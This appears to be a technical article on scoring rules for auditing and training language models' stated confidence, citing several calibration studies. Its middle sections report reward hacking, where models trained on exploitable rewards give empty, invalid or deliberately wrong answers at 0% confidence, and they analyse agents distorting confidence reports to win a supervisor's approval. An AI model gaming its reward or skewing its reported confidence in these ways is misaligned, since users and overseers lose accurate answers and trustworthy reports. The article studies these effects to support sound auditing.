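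The auditor can also ask the model how sure it is of its success rate. The simplest way is to ask for the probability of each possible number of right answers in the next 20 attempts. The auditor will observe this number, so ordinary strictly proper scores apply. A model that is certain of a 50% success rate should put most of the probability near ten. A model that has no idea of its success rate should give every number from 0 to 20 the same probability. If the success rate is 50%, the second forecast's logarithmic loss is about 0.82 nats higher on average. For a single attempt, both forecasts would give a 50% chance of success, so they would score the same.

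Each attempt has to be a separate conversation with the same prompt and settings, which the auditor should fix in advance. A success rate at one temperature may not hold at another.

### What remains unmeasured

Sampling a model's answer many times doesn't repeat the event it is predicting. Suppose a model names the winner of an upcoming election in 100 separate conversations and picks the same candidate every time. The answers will all be right or all be wrong, so the success rate will be either 0% or 100%. A model that gives its candidate a 60% chance should put 60% on a success rate of 100% and 40% on a rate of 0%, whether it has studied a close race in detail or knows almost nothing about the candidates. Both states of knowledge imply the same probabilities for all 100 grades, so the impossibility argument applies again.

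Pres and colleagues point out that the grades must also come from outside the model. If the answer key wrongly rejects the model's usual answer, more sampling only makes the auditor more certain of the wrong success rate.

Two limits from the tests of internal state still apply. An accurate forecast of the success rate may rely only on information an outsider could know, and the success rate doesn't measure belief.

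## Using a proper score as a training reward

Developers can also train a model on the score that an auditor would use to check it, usually with reinforcement learning. A program has the model answer each question several times, gives each reply a reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make replies with above-average rewards more likely. If the score is a loss, the program uses its negative as the reward.

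Training changes the model in whatever way raises the reward, and better calibration is only one such way. As an earlier example showed, a model can get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0%. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) produced this behaviour by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the Brier score as the only reward. Before this training, the model answered 63% of a set of questions correctly. It then began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to zero, while its Brier score and calibration error were both a perfect 0.

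### Choosing the answer and the confidence together

The obvious remedy is to pay for right answers as well:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − loss.

Suppose the model's answer has a chance p of being right, and the model honestly states p. With the Brier score, the expected loss is p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) = p².

This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With the logarithmic score, the expected reward is

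p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is p minus the entropy of p in nats. It is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65. A deliberately wrong answer stated at 0% earns no bonus and incurs no loss, so its reward is exactly 0. A model that is 60% sure of its best answer would therefore earn more by giving a wrong one on purpose.

| Chance that the honest answer is right | Bonus − Brier score | Bonus − 2 × Brier score | Bonus − logarithmic score |
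|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 30% | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 70% | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Deliberately wrong, stated at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the weight of the Brier score creates the same problem for answers with less than a 50% chance of being right.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. Let λ be the bonus for a right answer, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the losses for stating p when the answer is right and when it is wrong.

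1. The expected reward for an honest statement is λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).
2. If p rises slightly, the honest statement rises with it. Because the score is proper, the original statement was already the best one, so this small change in the statement has no first-order effect on the expected reward.
3. Only the higher chance of being right matters, and the slope is λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0).
4. Better answers therefore never lower the reward if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ at every p.

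For the Brier score, this difference is 1 − 2p, so a bonus of 1 is enough. For the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough. If the model can state only whole percentages from 1 to 99, the difference is at most ln 99, so a bonus of 4.6 is enough.

The reward for a right answer must be at least as high as the reward for a wrong answer stated with the same confidence. The logarithmic score with a bonus of 1 for a right answer doesn't meet this condition, because an answer stated at 10% confidence gets −1.30 if it is right and −0.11 if it is wrong.

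Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, extend the result to bonuses that depend on the stated confidence. They show that every reward that meets the condition is, apart from fixed amounts, a weighted average of the scores from quizzes with different values of t. In each quiz, a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t.

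The bonus minus the Brier score is one such average. Suppose someone draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), and a program submits the model's answer only if the model's stated confidence c is above t. On average, a right answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one loses c², as under the reward. Training a model on this reward therefore prepares it for users who differ in how much a mistake would harm them.

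### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call training on the bonus minus the Brier score "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", or RLCR. The model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence from 0 to 1. They trained the Qwen model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. The table shows results on new HotpotQA questions.

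| Training | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The model rewarded only for right answers apparently stated a confidence close to 100% almost every time, since its Brier score and calibration error both equal its error rate of 37%. RLCR removed nearly all of this overconfidence and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, but it did less to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. A model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% would have had a Brier score of 0.235, so the variation in RLCR's confidences improved the score by only about 0.025.

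The reward improved calibration more than the written analysis did. When Damani and colleagues asked the model that had been rewarded only for right answers to write the same analysis, its calibration error fell from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

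### Rewards that models exploit

Damani and colleagues also tested the logarithmic reward on a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with a confidence of 0. Under the logarithmic reward, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy was 0. Under the Brier reward, it was right 34.4% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward did not cause this collapse, and accuracy was 59.5%.

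Tan and colleagues found the exploit on ordinary question sets. They used different rewards to train a smaller Qwen model on a version of HotpotQA with some paragraphs missing, and sorted the test questions by difficulty.

| Reward | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, medium | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Bonus − Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
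| Bonus − 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Bonus − logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With the double-weighted Brier score, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. This fits the theory, because giving up increases the expected reward only when the chance of success is low. The model sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 to questions it would often have answered correctly, though a user might welcome that reply.

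The loss of accuracy varied widely between data sets. On one set of mathematics problems, both exploitable rewards reduced accuracy to almost zero. On another, the double-weighted Brier score had almost no effect, and the logarithmic reward lowered accuracy on hard problems only from 32% to 27%. Tan and colleagues do not establish what determines when a model finds the exploit. Normal accuracy on one kind of task is therefore weak evidence that the reward was safe.

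A reward that meets the condition can also give poor results in training. A model trained with one of the unexploitable rewards, a hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores, solved 33% of the easiest problems in one mathematics set, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for right answers. The condition covers what the best possible model would do, and training may not produce that model.

### Training only the stated confidence

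Developers can also avoid the joint choice by leaving the answer out of the training. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) generates the answer first, holds it fixed, and rewards only the stated confidence, a whole number from 0 to 10. The model can't raise its reward by giving a worse answer, so the logarithmic score is safe here, with a cap to prevent infinite losses.

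Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on trivia questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.346 to 0.023 and its AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. A probe of the model's hidden states had a similar calibration error but a lower AUROC (0.82).

Damani and colleagues tried a version of this approach with the Brier score, training only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was 0.53, compared with 0.69 for RLCR. They suggest that learning to answer and learning to judge the answer may reinforce each other.

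*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) needs no reinforcement learning. After the model has answered, the program reads the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each possible confidence i from 0 to 100, and computes

loss = Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²,

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the expected Brier score of a confidence drawn from the model's own probabilities. Since the program can calculate its slope directly, it doesn't have to wait for the model to try out different numbers. Li and colleagues prove that the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage nearest to its true chance of being right.

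The same loss equals (m − y)² plus the variance of the stated confidence, where m is the average stated confidence. Some evidential losses also have this form, and they reward false certainty. A model trained this way should end up with almost no spread between possible confidences, so an auditor can't use that spread to measure how unsure the model is of its own confidence.

On HotpotQA, this training reduced the calibration error of a Llama model from 0.480 to 0.041 and that of a Ministral model from 0.677 to 0.103. A Qwen model improved much less, from 0.631 to 0.421.

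Training a model to imitate target confidences can fail. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, had the small model Gemma 3 4B answer each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, then trained it to state a confidence based on how many answers were right. The preregistered plan kept only questions on which the most common answer was right, which left nearly all the targets at 95% and gave the model almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. After training, AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%.

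In a follow-up outside the registered plan, Cacioli put the other questions back. AUROC rose to 0.774, but accuracy was still only 49.7%, and the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%. The answers it gave 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those it gave 95% were right 77% of the time. These figures give a Brier score of about 0.21, whereas stating 22% and 77% would have given about 0.17. Neither experiment used a proper score as a reward, so they are evidence about the choice of training examples, not about scoring rules.

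### Five proper scores as rewards

If a model forecasts news events, it can't change what it is forecasting by giving a worse answer, so the same stated probability is best under every strictly proper score. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, tested whether the choice of score still matters. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a politician would win a particular election, and changed only the reward between runs. The table shows results on 965 new questions, with all scores written as losses, so lower is better.

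| Reward | Brier score | Logarithmic score (nats) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| No training | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The Beta(2,8) score gives more weight to errors at low probabilities, while the Beta(8,8) score concentrates its weight near 50%. Less than 1% of Beta(8,8)'s weight lies below 20%, so it scores forecasts of 5% and 15% almost the same. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, which may explain why the Beta(8,8) reward improved calibration so little.

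Turtel and colleagues also estimated where the improvements came from. The model trained on the Brier score gained most from using more relevant information, while the one trained on the logarithmic score gained more from reducing random variation between its forecasts. The two models' scores were so close that which one scored better depended on the training run, but the difference in where their gains came from held up across three random seeds. Turtel and colleagues ran the training only once for each of the other three rewards. The models also wrote replies of very different lengths, so they didn't all use the same amount of computation.

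As with variance training on the Gaussian NLL, propriety determines the best statement but not how training reaches it. Some training methods even make the score improper. One common method subtracts the average reward for a question from each reply's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question.

Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and the model makes two forecasts, 60% and 80%. Both are off by 10 points, so their expected Brier scores are equal. If the event happens, the 80% forecast is better by 0.12. If it doesn't, the 60% forecast is better by 0.28, and this larger margin balances the lower chance of that outcome. But dividing by the standard deviation makes the two margins equal. The 80% forecast then scores better on average, because it is the better one seven times in ten, and training pushes the model towards 100%, as absolute error did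 with the bent coin. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the scores' incentives, and Damani and colleagues also left it out.

### When a higher confidence also earns something else

Training rarely rewards a model for calibration alone. Bani-Harouni and colleagues cite a finding that reward models, which imitate human preferences to score replies during training, tend to give higher scores to replies that state high confidence.

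Suppose a model that states r earns the negative Brier score plus a benefit of a·r. Its expected reward is

−(r − p)² − p(1 − p) + a·r,

which is highest at r = p + a/2. If a is 0.2, a model whose true chance is 70% should state 80%. With the logarithmic score, the same benefit would move the best statement only to about 74%.

An auditor who knows a can undo this shift by subtracting a/2. But with the Brier score, every model with a true chance of at least 1 − a/2 states 100%. If a is 0.2, the auditor can't tell a 90% chance from a 99% one.

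The problem is harder when a decision depends on the stated confidence. In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an agent that gets a proper score for its report and also gains if a supervisor approves its plan based on that report. Earlier work had shown that truthful reporting fails unless the chance of approval rises linearly with the report, and even a linear rule shifts the agent's best report, as above. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the supervisor's best rule is never linear, unless approval is worth too much to the agent. A supervisor who uses the reports optimally therefore gives the agent a reason to distort them.

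The supervisor can still make the right decisions by setting the approval threshold above the chance of success it wants. Suppose it wants to approve plans with at least an 80% chance of success, the agent's score is the Brier score, and approval is worth 0.01 to the agent. An agent that believes the chance is p but reports r loses (r − p)² on average. If the threshold is 90%, an agent at exactly 80% would lose 0.01 by reporting 90%, which equals the value of approval. Agents between 80% and 90% therefore report 90% and are approved, agents above 90% are approved on honest reports, and agents below 80% do better by reporting honestly, so every decision is right. Lovén and Tarkoma show that such a threshold exists for every strictly proper score, provided that approval is worth no more than what an agent at the supervisor's desired minimum would lose by reporting 100%, which is 0.04 in this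 example.

The supervisor has to know what approval is worth to the agent. If it is worth 0.04 instead of 0.01, agents with a 70% chance of success will also meet the 90% threshold. For a language model, nobody can look this value up, and training may not have produced an agent that weighs the two rewards at all. The theory also describes other solutions, each with a drawback. A supervisor can offset the agent's interest in the decision with a payment, or choose partly at random so that every decision remains possible whatever the agent reports.

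### Trained confidence on new kinds of task

The table shows calibration errors before and after training, first on the kind of task used in training and then on other kinds. Where a study used several data sets of one kind, the table gives the average error.

| Training | Same kind, before | Same kind, after | Other kinds, before | Other kinds, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
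| RLCR on mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Rewarding Doubt on trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| ConfTuner on HotpotQA (Llama) | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |

Training reduced the error on new tasks in every row, but the remaining error was much larger than on the training tasks. The averages also include tasks where training didn't help. Rewarding Doubt reduced the error on medical exam questions from 0.45 to 0.11, but on commonsense questions the error was 0.28 before training and 0.29 after.

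Some of the improvement on new tasks could come from a general drop in confidence, which would help any overconfident model. But AUROC also rose, which is evidence that the models learned more than to lower their confidence in general. For RLCR trained on HotpotQA, it rose from 0.54 to 0.68 on other kinds of task. For Rewarding Doubt, it rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on the medical questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on the commonsense ones.

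*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for the remaining error. Before training, the three models it examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their replies. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces. The paper proves that how strongly training pushes a model to state a given number more or less often is proportional to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never states "30%" therefore learns very slowly when to state it.

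After RLCR training on mathematics, a Qwen model's self-reported confidence still mostly took a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Wang and colleagues therefore added supervised training before the reinforcement learning, with equal numbers of examples at every level of confidence. With this addition, RLCR's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.09 on mathematics and from 0.31 to 0.18 on other kinds of reasoning, and accuracy rose slightly on both. Cacioli's failed experiment also suggests that training needs examples of low confidence.

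### Auditing a model trained on the score

An auditor needs to test such a model on new questions, including kinds of task that its training didn't cover. Even then, a good result on one new task can be a coincidence. Damani and colleagues found that the model rewarded only for right answers seemed well calibrated on a set of commonsense questions, because it always stated a confidence between 85% and 100% and happened to be right about 90% of the time.

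The auditor also needs a different grader from the one used in training. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time, but the training grader reverses 5% of the grades. It then marks 90.5% of the answers as right, so the reward is highest if the model states 90.5% confidence. An audit with the same grader would find perfect calibration. Only an independent grader would reveal that the model is underconfident.

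Evaluating a model on a second score helps because the model may do best on the score used to train it. In the experiment by Turtel and colleagues, the model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score, and the one trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score, though by small margins. Training on the Brier score may also leave false claims of near-certainty in place, because it gives the model almost no incentive to correct them. Evaluating with the logarithmic score would reveal them.

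Accuracy needs its own comparison, ideally against a version of the model trained only to answer correctly, with separate results for easy and hard questions.

Finally, a developer can optimise a model's audit score without training on the audit. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, each on its own set of 1,000 questions, and publishes the best result. If every version is right 70% of the time and always states 70%, the best of the ten Brier scores will, by chance, be about 0.009 lower than the true value. That is larger than the gap between any two of the five trained forecasting models in Turtel and colleagues' experiment. The auditor should therefore keep the questions private and test the chosen version on a new set.
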